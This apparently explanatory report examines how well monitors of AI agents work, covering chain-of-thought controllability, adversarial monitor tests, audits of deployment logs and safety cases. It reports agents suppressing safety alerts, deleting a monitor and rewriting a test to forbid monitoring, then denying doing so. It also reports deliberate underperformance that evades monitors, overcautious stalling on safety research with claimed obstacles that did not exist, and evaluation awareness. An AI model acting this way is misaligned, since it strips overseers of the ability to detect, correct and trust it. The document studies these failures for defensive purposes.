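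OpenAI denies that the architecture caused the loss of monitorability. Tomek Korbak, who now works there, attributes the loss to the models' growing intelligence, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. The natural way to check would be an ablation that compares a model trained with loops to one trained without them, keeping everything else the same.

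### Control over the chain of thought

Even if a model has to write out its plan in its reasoning text, it might disguise the plan. OpenAI measures a related ability, called controllability, with a suite of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning text, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. A high score is a concern for monitoring because it suggests that the model could also shape its reasoning for other purposes.

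In March 2026 the results were reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gave a score of 0.3% and concluded that better reasoning had probably not brought more ability to disguise it. Six months later the picture was very different:

| Model | Length of reasoning compared | Successfully controlled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 10,000 characters | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 10,000 characters | 0.3% |
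| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 750–1,250 tokens | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 750–1,250 tokens | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 750–1,250 tokens | 60.9% |

The first two rows are not comparable with the other three. At about four characters per token, 10,000 characters is about 2,500 tokens, and longer reasoning is harder to control. The later scores also come only from question-answering tasks, though OpenAI found that scores on these tasks closely track those on the full suite. The change in method may explain some or all of the increase from 0.3% to 1.7%, but it can't explain the increase from 1.7% to 60.9%, because the three later models were all compared at the same length.

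Matching by length might also bias the comparison. Astra tends to reason briefly, so the problems on which it writes 1,000 tokens are probably harder than those on which GPT-5.5 writes that many. Harder tasks lowered control in earlier research, so any such bias would make Astra's score too low. In its own test, the UK AI Security Institute also found a large increase, from 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 93% for Astra.

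The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes the study that introduced the measure, in which more than 13 models scored between 0.1% and 36.1%, most of them below 10%. Reinforcement learning had cut models' control over their reasoning by more than a factor of ten, which suggested that further training of this kind would keep it low. But OpenAI found that Astra's control rose during reinforcement learning, and it is still investigating the cause. The company is "fairly confident" that it did not directly reward particular reasoning text to any significant extent, and "quite confident" that changes in architecture don't explain the difference. The rise accompanied Astra's greater ability to work without writing out its reasoning.

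The researchers said in March that they did not understand why control was so low. The observed trend had no agreed explanation, so it was a poor basis for predicting the next model's results.

The measure is also only a proxy. Writing in lowercase on request differs from concealing a plan, and a model that can do both may have no tendency to conceal its plans. Testers have to measure the monitor's recall to find out what the higher scores mean for monitoring.

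### What the monitors caught

OpenAI first tested monitors on Astra without encouraging it to evade them, using the evaluation suite of Guan and colleagues. The score multiplies the monitor's recall by the share of harmless cases it leaves unflagged. The monitor scored lower on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol across most lengths of reasoning, whether it read only the chain of thought or everything. Most of the gap in the chain-of-thought-only test came from Astra's shorter reasoning, which often left out the evidence the monitor needed. In several environments the gap largely closed once Astra's reasoning was as long as Sol's, but in two it remained.

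A monitor that read only actions had higher recall on Astra than on Sol. Part of this improvement came from greater transparency, because Astra's answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. In one environment, however, recall was higher only because Astra hid its violation less skilfully, so higher recall does not always mean that a model is more transparent.

OpenAI then ran adversarial tests, in which it instructed the model to misbehave and, in some conditions, to avoid detection. The results for Astra varied enormously with the kind of harm and with what the monitor could read:

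| Task Astra was told to do | Monitor reads | Told to avoid detection? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack an off-limits decoy system | Chain of thought | No | 100% recall |
| Attack an off-limits decoy system | Everything | In some runs | 100% recall |
| Disable a test monitor outside its sandbox | Everything | Yes | No successful evasion |
| Solve an unrelated maths problem in secret | Everything | Yes | Always detected |
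| Give wrong answers about dangerous topics | Chain of thought | Yes | Recall below 11% |
| Underperform at programming | Chain of thought | Yes | 0% recall |
| Underperform at programming | Everything (first layer of OpenAI's production monitor) | Yes | 2.1% recall |

The maths test is the most direct check of the theoretical argument. OpenAI chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, so that it had to reason in writing. Astra could solve them while working on a programming task, but the full monitor detected this every time. This supports the claim that long reasoning has to appear somewhere in what the model writes. However, the monitor was set up to look for irrelevant mathematics, which is easier to spot than, say, a slightly biased plan for an experiment.

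Deliberately underperforming takes little extra reasoning, so the argument offers no protection there. Monitoring the actions doesn't help much either, because a deliberate mistake looks like an honest one. On the questions about dangerous topics, both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9% when told to. The monitor that read the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors, even when Sol was told to avoid detection. OpenAI's production monitor caught almost none of either model's deliberate errors on this task, whatever the instructions. On the programming task, it caught fewer than half of Astra's, even when Astra was not told to hide them. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably.

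These recall figures depend on the monitor as well as the model. For sabotage of OpenAI's own code, a specialised monitor that read everything and accepted many false alarms caught almost all of it. The production system pages the security team only for alarms it rates as urgent enough, and Astra sometimes avoided triggering an alarm of the highest priority. Reporting only the specialised monitor's results would therefore overstate how often a person would learn of the sabotage in time.

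These tests mainly show what a model is able to do, so they provide limited evidence about how it behaves when nobody has told it to misbehave. OpenAI also reports that Astra violates restrictions less often than its predecessor, and on that basis considers it safe enough to release. In the decoy test, however, telling Astra about the monitor without asking the model to evade it substantially lowered the chain-of-thought monitor's recall, which is evidence about inclination as well as ability. The same information made no clear difference in the test with dangerous topics.

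A model could also behave differently because it recognises the test. Exame (2026) reports a November study in which OpenAI checked how often six of its models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated. They did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real programming sessions analysed. Astra can also affect measurements of its own monitorability. When OpenAI asked models to be less monitorable, recall fell for Astra but stayed about the same for GPT-5.6 Sol. A good score on such a test is therefore weaker evidence for a model like Astra than it was for earlier models.

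The next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, continued the trend. In a summary quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI states that the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Monitors that read both its reasoning and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

### When more text led to more misses

Giving a monitor the chain of thought can make it less accurate, even though it could in principle ignore the extra text, because language models don't reliably ignore text that misleads them. The UK AI Security Institute had GPT-6.2 Astra check records of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in a security simulation. According to Exame, the monitor missed 19% of the violations when it read only the actions and 51% when it also read the full chain of thought.

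OpenAI's documentation does not give the number of records used in the comparison or the reason the monitor got worse. If both figures are whole-number roundings for the same set of violations, the set contained at least 37, the smallest number that can produce both percentages. With 37 independent violations, chance would be an unlikely explanation for a gap of 32 points. But if the records were repeated runs of a few scenarios, the effective sample would be much smaller.

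The miss rates alone don't show whether the monitor became worse at telling violations from harmless behaviour or just raised alarms less readily, as may have happened in AutoMonitor-Bench. If it only raised alarms less readily, a lower threshold could recover some of the lost recall.

The choice of monitor may have mattered too. OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, and the institute says this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. It also warns that models from the same family may share blind spots.

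Other evidence points the opposite way. In its March tests of GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI found that monitors that could read the chain of thought were substantially more informative than monitors that read only actions. It found the same on average for GPT-6 Astra, despite Astra's lower scores. Exame also mentions research presented at the machine learning conference ICML in which reading the reasoning exposed problems that were invisible in the actions.

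These findings may be compatible. Many tasks in OpenAI's suite require the monitor to determine why a model gave an answer, for instance whether a hint influenced it, and the monitor often can't tell this from the actions alone. In a security simulation, the actions may already show the violation, so the reasoning would mainly add a plausible excuse. Nobody has yet tested this explanation. A good test would give several monitors from different developers the same records with and without the reasoning, with each monitor's threshold set to produce the same false-alarm rate in both conditions. It would report recall separately for violations visible in the actions and those that are not.

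Until then, a team could have one monitor read only the actions and another read everything, and investigate when either raises an alarm. By the institute's figures, the actions-only monitor catches 81% of violations on its own, so the pair would miss at most 19%. The team would have to pay for two monitors and review the false alarms of both.

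## What deployment records can show

A record of real use may include misbehaviour that nobody thought to test for. In March 2026 OpenAI described five months of monitoring the AI agents that write code inside the company. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports these results:

- The monitor read tens of millions of trajectories, which are records of what an agent did during a task.
- About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity. Many of these came from staff who were deliberately provoking misbehaviour to test the system.
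- No real conversation triggered the highest level of alert, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misbehaviour such as coherent scheming.
- The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, along with others that they hadn't.

It is tempting to conclude that the monitor misses very little and that serious misbehaviour almost never happens. The record doesn't establish either.

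### Why missed cases stay unknown

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that human reviewers examine the activity a monitor has flagged. The reviewers learn how many alarms were real, but not how many harmful sessions the monitor missed. They need both numbers to calculate the monitor's recall, which is the share of harmful sessions it flags.

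Suppose 300 of the 1,000 alerts concerned real misbehaviour that nobody had provoked. The company's records would look the same whether the monitor missed another 15 such cases, for a recall of 95%, or another 3,000, for a recall of 9%.

The absence of top-level alerts has the same weakness. If an agent schemed well enough to evade the monitor, OpenAI would have counted that conversation among the millions without an alert.

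Employees' reports don't depend on the monitor, so they provide a partial check on it. But GovAI points out that if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour, flagging everything they report is weak evidence that the monitor catches most misbehaviour. Suppose 20% of misbehaviour is obvious, and the monitor catches all of that but only 10% of the rest. It will flag everything employees report, but its overall recall will be 28%.

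### Auditing sessions without an alarm

To estimate how many harmful sessions a monitor misses, people can read a random sample of the sessions it did not flag. If there are 10 million unflagged sessions and reviewers find no harm in a sample of 3,000, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that at most about 0.1% of the unflagged sessions are harmful. That could still mean up to about 10,000 missed cases. If the monitor correctly flagged 300 harmful sessions, its recall could be as low as about 3%.

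At five minutes a session, this audit takes 250 hours. To show that recall is at least 90%, the company would have to establish that the monitor missed at most 33 cases among the 10 million sessions. It would need to read roughly 850,000 sessions without finding any harm, which would take about 70,000 hours.

A small audit is still worth doing because it could reveal that the monitor is much worse than expected. One harmful session among the 3,000 would suggest that the monitor had missed about 3,300, although that estimate would be very uncertain.

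Reading sessions that scored just below the threshold helps the team find errors to fix, but does little to show that errors are rare elsewhere. Suppose the team reads 1,500 of the 100,000 highest-scoring unflagged sessions and 1,500 of the other 9.9 million. If the monitor ranks cases reasonably well, this audit will probably find more of its misses. But if the audit finds nothing, the upper limit on missed cases in the larger group is nearly 20,000, because only half of the sessions the team read came from that group.

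These limits also assume that reviewers recognise harm when they read it. If they recognise only half of the harmful sessions, the limit from the original audit doubles to about 20,000.

### How much a clean record can prove

A company might want evidence that the worst harms happen less than once in a billion sessions. Engineers faced a similar problem with software for aircraft and other systems that lives depend on. In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, and separately Ricky Butler and George Finelli, argued that nobody can demonstrate such low failure rates by running a system and waiting to see whether it fails.

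Suppose failures occur at random at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The probability of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$, so a clean record of $T$ hours supports

$$\lambda \le \frac{3}{T}$$

with 95% confidence. A common target for catastrophic failures in aviation is one per billion hours. Demonstrating it would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. With a thousand copies running at once, it would still take 340 years.

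Littlewood and Strigini also asked what an observer should expect after a clean record. If the observer starts with a flat prior, which treats every value of $\lambda$ as equally plausible, the probability of another $t$ hours without a failure is

$$\int_0^\infty T e^{-\lambda T}\, e^{-\lambda t}\, d\lambda = \frac{T}{T+t}.$$

After one clean year, the chance of a second is 50%. The observer would need 99 clean years before the chance of another reached 99%. Someone with good independent reasons to trust the design could start from a more favourable prior, but most of their confidence would then come from those reasons, not the record.

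Adding a backup monitor doesn't solve the problem. If two monitors each miss one harmful case in 1,000 and their errors are independent, they will both miss the same case only once in a million. But Butler and Finelli pointed out that engineers can't simply assume that redundant programs fail independently, and that confirming it would take about as much testing as measuring the combined failure rate directly. For these two monitors, that would mean about 3 million harmful cases without both missing the same one.

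OpenAI's record has the same limits. If its agents complete 10 million sessions a month, 3 billion sessions would take 25 years. Someone would also have to confirm that no session involved the harm in question, since harm can occur without triggering an alert.

The record is also direct evidence only about the system that produced it. Between March and September 2026, OpenAI moved from GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-5.6 Sol and then to GPT-6 Astra. Experience with an older model is some evidence about a newer one, but using it requires an argument that the two are alike in the ways that matter. Without that argument, the count of clean sessions restarts at zero. The same is true after a change to the monitor or to the tools that agents can use.

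A company can still establish more modest claims. If reviewers who reliably recognise a certain kind of harm read 30,000 random sessions and find no cases, that would show that the harm occurs in at most about one session in 10,000.

### Sessions the monitor never read

An audit drawn from the monitor's own logs can't include sessions that never reached the monitor. These are failures of coverage, as distinct from failures of detection, in which the monitor reads a harmful session and doesn't flag it. To find failures of coverage, a company needs a separate list of everything its agents ran, perhaps from computing bills.

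In July and August 2026, two non-profit organisations, METR and Redwood Research, each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring. They reported in October that agents could in principle have escaped monitoring in several ways, and that it did not cover a noticeable share of agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models. OpenAI had put its coverage of internal coding traffic at 99.9% in March, but the two estimates count different traffic, so they do not show that coverage fell. The public findings also do not show how often, if ever, agents escaped monitoring.

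External reviewers of OpenAI's monitoring system found problems that five months of alerts could not have revealed, because a monitor cannot raise alarms about sessions it never receives. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was expanding it. OpenAI says it has since fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified this. They agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact.

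Two incidents in October, described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, showed that agents could weaken monitoring during ordinary work. In the first, a researcher asked an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol to build test tasks from feedback on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and told it not to post anything there. When the monitor in the agent's pipeline stalled, the agent at first concluded that the ban did not cover automatic safety alerts. It then reversed itself and had a second agent suppress the alerts. The monitor continued to record its findings, but nobody received an alert. This alerting failure could have kept people from learning of a problem even if coverage and detection had been perfect.

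The second incident was a failure of coverage. A user asked an agent running GPT-6 Astra to copy part of another program without changing the user's existing tools. The agent's changes removed the monitor and replaced a test that required monitoring with one that required that there be no monitoring. When the user asked the agent whether it had removed the monitor, it said it had not.

OpenAI has also seen several cases in which an agent launched a new deployment with monitoring turned off, so the monitor still covered the agent but not the new deployment.

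According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, OpenAI believes that in October both agents interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safeguards. OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation and is testing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring and look for reasons to justify doing so.

A monitor's overall recall depends on what share of harmful sessions it never reads. Suppose it reads 95% of all sessions and catches 90% of the harmful ones it reads. If harm is equally common in read and unread sessions, overall recall is 85.5%. If half of all harmful sessions are among the unread 5%, perhaps because misbehaving agents are more likely to turn monitoring off, overall recall is only 45%.

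### Poor work that raised no alarm

The clearest failure of detection involved GPT-6 Astra's work on safety research. In OpenAI's account, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, the company's monitors did not flag the model's behaviour as misalignment. OpenAI first noticed the problem on 20 August, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* (2026). Researchers reported that the model added unnecessary preconditions, abandoned working solutions, and claimed to have met nonexistent obstacles. One project on sabotage by AI models made no progress for days, then advanced quickly once the researcher switched to another model.

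In March the monitor flagged everything employees reported. By August employees were reporting a problem the monitors had missed. The March result was therefore a poor guide to how the monitors would handle a new model and subtler misbehaviour.

To check the reports, OpenAI built pairs of programming tasks with the same technical content. It changed only the names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like work on making models more capable. It also searched records of employees' real use of Codex, its programming agent:

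| GPT-6 Astra | Safety work | Capabilities work |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring items completed in the paired tasks | 10% | 16% |
| Real requests where it wrote that it would withhold help without saying so | 0.25% | 0.11% |
| Real requests it openly refused | 1.63% | 0.56% |
| Real requests where its reasoning expressed ethical doubt | 7.9% | 2.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap on the paired tasks, so a record of its behaviour would have given no warning of Astra's gap, which grew from almost nothing to 6 percentage points during reinforcement learning.

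Leaving out open refusals reduced the gap to 5 points. Leaving out the runs in which Astra wrote that it would withhold help reduced it only to 4.7. Astra therefore did most of the poor work without writing down a decision that a monitor could have caught. If the same is true of real use, the 0.25% in the table covers only a small part of the problem. OpenAI also describes that figure as a possible lower bound.

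The gap fell to 0.75 points when OpenAI excluded every run whose reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. This suggests that such doubts are involved but doesn't prove that they cause the poor work. Doubts may arise mostly on tasks that Astra does badly for some other reason, and excluding those runs would also shrink the gap.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research. OpenAI's simplest explanation is that Astra was too cautious, which fits the finding that telling it to be careful widened the gap by 50%. OpenAI can't rule out motives that Astra did not write down.

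OpenAI's adversarial tests, in which its monitors usually missed Astra's deliberate underperformance, had predicted this failure better than its deployment record did.

This also makes it harder to interpret a fall in the number of alarms. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI presents this as evidence of better alignment. Let $h$ be the share of harmful tasks, $r$ the monitor's recall and $f$ its false-alarm rate. The share of tasks flagged is

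$$h\,r + (1-h)\,f.$$

If false alarms are negligible, halving $h$ halves the number of flags, but so does halving $r$. Other tests suggest that Astra violates restrictions less often, so at least part of the fall in flags may reflect less misbehaviour. To find out how much, OpenAI would need to measure each model's recall on the same kinds of misbehaviour.

Counting published incidents is an even worse way to measure trends. In September OpenAI disclosed six new ones, including a case in which many instances of a model in training added instructions to their own task summaries to conceal mistakes from the user. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its disclosures had been ad hoc and less frequent than ideal. Its new policy gives priority to new mechanisms and surprising findings. That is sensible for helping other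 developers learn, but a common and familiar kind of misbehaviour could increase without appearing in the reports more often.

### Why models behave differently in tests

Developers rely on deployment records partly because models may behave differently in tests. One possible reason is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied this at OpenAI by comparing six models in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. The test measured whether agents respected warnings they encountered while working.

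Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six models behaved worse in the test than in real use, with success rates between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points lower. They did so even though they wrote that they suspected a test in most test attempts but in far fewer real cases, which might be expected to improve their behavior in the test.

The explanation seems to be how the models interpreted the test's purpose. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, but in 22.8% when they interpreted it as a test of resisting malicious instructions, presumably because a warning then looked like an attacker's text.

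Hsu and Arnesen tested this experimentally. Telling agents that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them the test's correct purpose and telling them an incorrect one shifted their success substantially, in opposite directions. This is good evidence that beliefs about a test's purpose affect behaviour. It is less clear how much of the gap between testing and real use these beliefs explain, because the test cases only approximately matched the real ones. If the real warnings were easier to interpret, the agents would have done better in real use whatever they believed.

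Awareness of being tested can also make a model look safer than it is. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to cheat. Telling the models that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but its predecessor's only from 57% to 53%. The models learned something about the test's purpose as well as its existence, so the result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's. peralice calls the work very tentative, and this comparison used only one environment.

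The error can go in either direction, so developers can't simply apply a standard correction to test results. For the same reason, a monitor's recall on test cases may not carry over to real ones.

Counting written suspicions can also miss those a model doesn't write down. Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 risk report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The report adds that the models may know more about how developers monitor them than researchers think, which would weaken confidence that they can't exploit gaps in monitoring.

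Starting from real conversations can make tests more realistic. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a method that uses conversations from a recent deployment, with identifying details removed, to simulate how a new model would behave in the same situations. A model may still detect inconsistencies in simulated tool responses, and Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that a setting that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Such simulations are a good way to estimate a monitor's false alarms before release, but they are less useful for measuring recall because ordinary conversations contain few harmful cases.

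### What companies could publish

GovAI studied the information that OpenAI and Anthropic publish about offline monitoring, in which monitors and people review an agent's actions after it has taken them. It concludes that outsiders can't judge how well either company's monitoring works overall. It recommends that companies report:

- the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment;
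- the share of seeded attacks that the whole monitoring system sends to human reviewers;
- the share of those attacks that the reviewers escalate;
- the time between an attack and its detection.

GovAI also recommends making the seeded attacks resemble what a misaligned model might really do, since otherwise the second and third figures mean little.

The figures need to cover the whole process because losses multiply. Suppose a company monitors 95% of its agents' sessions, sends 90% of the attacks in those sessions to reviewers, and escalates 80% of the attacks the reviewers see. If attacks are equally likely in monitored and unmonitored sessions, only

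$$0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.80 \approx 68\%$$

lead to a response. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag seeded attacks, but GovAI notes that later filters can discard some of these before anyone reads them. The published recall is therefore an upper limit on the share that reaches a person.

Even when a monitor detects a problem, an agent can do a lot before anyone stops it. On 20 September, an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the training run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

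A random audit of unflagged sessions would be a useful addition to GovAI's list, because seeded attacks cover only the kinds of harm that someone has thought of. But even an audit might have missed Astra's poor work on safety research, because a single session would often have looked like a model struggling with a hard task. That is why OpenAI needed matched pairs of tasks to confirm the pattern.

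## Combining the evidence into a decision

A company deciding whether to rely on a monitor may have a theorem, some test results and a few months of records, none of which is enough alone. Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power combine such evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

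### From a theorem to a claim about use

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this monitor misses at most 5% of harmful sessions". An argument connects the claim to evidence. A defeater is a specific reason the argument might be wrong.

Suppose the company in the running example sets its threshold by conformal calibration. The theorem then provides most of the argument, but the company needs evidence for each assumption:

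| Assumption | Possible evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Future harmful sessions resemble the calibration cases | Recall on harmful sessions found by random audits | Attackers have begun rewording their requests |
| The labels are correct | Two experts label a sample independently | Both experts follow the same mistaken guideline |
| The model and threshold are unchanged | Version records | An update altered the activations that the monitor reads |
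| Every session reaches the monitor | A count of sessions from computing bills | An agent launched a job with monitoring turned off |

Small doubts about the assumptions add up. If the company is 95% confident in each of the four, it can be only 80% confident that all of them hold, unless it knows how the doubts are related. Let $q$ be the probability that at least one assumption is false, and $\alpha$ the miss rate that the theorem promises if they are all true. If we assume the worst, that the monitor misses everything when an assumption fails, then

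$$P(\text{miss}) \le (1-q)\,\alpha + q.$$

With $q = 20\%$ and $\alpha = 5\%$, the limit is 24%. Using a stronger theorem to reduce $\alpha$ to 0.1% would lower the limit only to about 20%, while halving $q$ to 10% would lower it to 14.5%. This company should therefore test the assumptions before it looks for a stronger theorem.

### Which steps are proofs and which are measurements

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) shows in detail how proofs and measurements can be combined. The sketch concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. Developers train the agent through debates in which a "prover" breaks an answer into smaller claims and an "estimator" assigns each a probability. A model that simulates human judges decides who wins. The debates continue after deployment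 and cover every answer and action, so they partly serve as a monitor.

The developer has to defend four claims. Training has made the agent good at the debate game. An agent that plays the game well gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases. That share stays small during deployment. Errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm. These are the main steps beneath them:

| Step | Support in the sketch |
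|---|---|
| Debaters with realistic computing power can play the game nearly optimally | Proof |
| Training has settled down | Measurement of diminishing returns, and a check that outputs look reasonable |
| The agent isn't avoiding strategies that would have earned more reward | Missing |
| A debate gives nearly the same answers as an exhaustive search of every argument and counterargument | Proof |
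| Human judges have limited systematic error | Measurement in trial debates |
| The simulated judge matches the human judges | Tests of whether the judge model is capable of deception |
| Small errors in the probabilities don't change the answer | Blank |
| The error rate stays low in deployment | Continued training, and evidence that it is set up correctly |

Even with both proofs, the developer wouldn't know whether the agent's answers are true. One proof only compares a debate with an exhaustive search too large for anyone to run. Whether that search would find the truth depends partly on the judges, whom the developer has to test. Buhl and colleagues also list a defeater that good judges might not catch. A debater could use one word in two senses in different parts of an argument, and a judge who saw only one part at a time would find nothing wrong.

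The most serious gap is that a model might deliberately avoid certain good arguments during training so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues have several ideas for ruling this out but no reliable method, and they call their belief that this is the main way training could fail "mostly a hunch". They conclude that nobody can yet make a strong argument from the sketch. A developer who announced only the two theorems would give a much more favourable impression.

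The last of the four claims also limits where the argument applies. In the sketch, the agent works in an offline data centre that developers reset after a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, so a few errors should do little damage. An agent that could cause a disaster with one action would need a different safety case, even if its error rate were the same.

### Confirmation bias

People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher, has criticised safety cases for inviting this confirmation bias. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the safety case had missed the danger, and that the people who prepared it had widely assumed the aircraft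 was safe anyway.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby respond with Assurance 2.0, a method that keeps safety cases but requires their writers to search for defeaters (reasons the argument might fail) and record how they dealt with each one. Writers must also consider how strongly each piece of evidence favours the claim over its opposite. By this standard, OpenAI's finding in March that its monitor had flagged everything employees reported would be weak evidence, since a much weaker monitor could have done the same.

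This is a clear improvement, but authors can list only the defeaters they think of, and they may still want the project to go ahead. Outside reviewers, such as those who examined OpenAI's monitoring, can help with both problems.

### OpenAI's plans

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that AI safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

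According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend:

- live monitoring with high recall, with alerts that can automatically pause a run;
- records of agents' activity that nobody can alter;
- automated graders that can't see the model's chain of thought, so that training doesn't teach the model to evade monitors that read it;
- tracking how often models recognise tests, with limits beyond which work must stop.

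These are sensible safeguards, and most of them protect an assumption that monitoring depends on. But a safety case also needs evidence that the safeguards work. A claim of "high recall", for instance, is hard to interpret without the measured recall, the false-alarm rate and a description of the test cases. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment.

OpenAI went further in October, after its agents had weakened monitoring during ordinary work. Under the plan that Help Net Security describes, each type of workload will need its own safety case for monitoring, and an automatic check will shut down jobs that fall short. TechRadar's *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails* adds that this includes workloads with no safety case. An unmonitored job would then stop by default instead of running until somebody noticed it.

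Agents could undermine the plan by editing the check that terminates workloads. One of the October agents rewrote a test that required monitoring, so the check must be somewhere agents can't edit it. The plan also risks repeating the Nimrod's history, because a team whose job will stop without a safety case has a strong incentive to write one quickly. Somebody outside the team should decide whether the safety case is good enough.

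### A backup that might be perfect

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described the company's overall approach as defence in depth, in which other layers of protection help if one fails. How much protection a second layer adds depends on how often it fails in the same cases as the first.

In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) identified a case in which the calculation is simple. They had in mind Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. One depends on about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody expected it to be free of faults. The other is hard-wired and so simple that it might contain no design faults.

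Let $p_A$ be the probability that the complex system, A, fails when the reactor needs to shut down. Let $p_B$ be the probability that the simple system, B, is imperfect, meaning that it has a fault that could ever make it fail. The argument then takes three steps:

1. The reactor is unprotected only if both systems fail.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect, so the probability that both fail is at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
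3. B's perfection is a fixed fact about its whole design. Once $p_A$ is known, learning that B has a fault somewhere does not change the chance that A will fail this time, so the two probabilities multiply.

$$P(\text{both fail}) \le p_A \times p_B = 0.001 \times 0.01 = 0.00001.$$

The figure of one in 100,000 is an average over two possibilities. There is a 99% chance that B is perfect and the pair never fails, and a 1% chance that the pair fails as often as one time in 1,000. This differs from a steady failure rate, which matters when even a few failures would be a catastrophe.

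The calculation also leaves out mistakes that affect both systems, such as a wrong safety requirement. Littlewood and Rushby suggest allowing another 0.00001 for these, which doubles the total to about 0.00002. They doubt that assessors can justify a much smaller allowance, so improving either system would soon stop helping.

Assessors do not know $p_A$ and $p_B$ exactly either. Littlewood and Rushby cite the rule of multiplying the claims and adding the doubts. An assessor who is 95% confident that $p_A$ is below 0.0001 and 90% confident that $p_B$ is below 0.0001 can be 85% confident that the pair's failure probability is below 0.00000001.

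### Why a learned monitor gets no credit from the theorem

A probe or a language-model judge is almost certainly imperfect. Testers have found misses in most of the monitors they have examined, and a single observed failure refutes a claim of perfection. With $p_B = 1$, the bound becomes

$$0.001 \times 1 = 0.001,$$

which is A's failure rate without any backup.

A learned monitor could still be useful as a backup, because the bound makes the very pessimistic assumption that an imperfect B fails every time A does. But the theorem gives no reason to expect any benefit, so the company has to measure how often both monitors miss the same case.

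A simple rule about actions is more likely to be perfect. For example, a gate that stops a program just before it deletes a file is small enough to verify formally. The gate is especially valuable against an opponent who can always get past the learned monitor, because even when $p_A$ is 1, the bound is still $p_B$, or 1% in the example.

Even a perfect gate only enforces the rule that people gave it. Littlewood and Rushby describe a monitor on American Airlines Flight 903 that treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as evidence of faulty data, because such rates seemed physically implausible. In May 1997 the aircraft stalled and did roll that fast. The monitor, working exactly as specified, triggered an automatic reset that blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover. A company that lets a monitor act automatically should therefore ask what the action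 would do if a false alarm came at the worst possible moment.

### Stacked monitors

Most stacks of AI monitors contain only fallible ones. Suppose two monitors each miss a share $m$ of harmful cases, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

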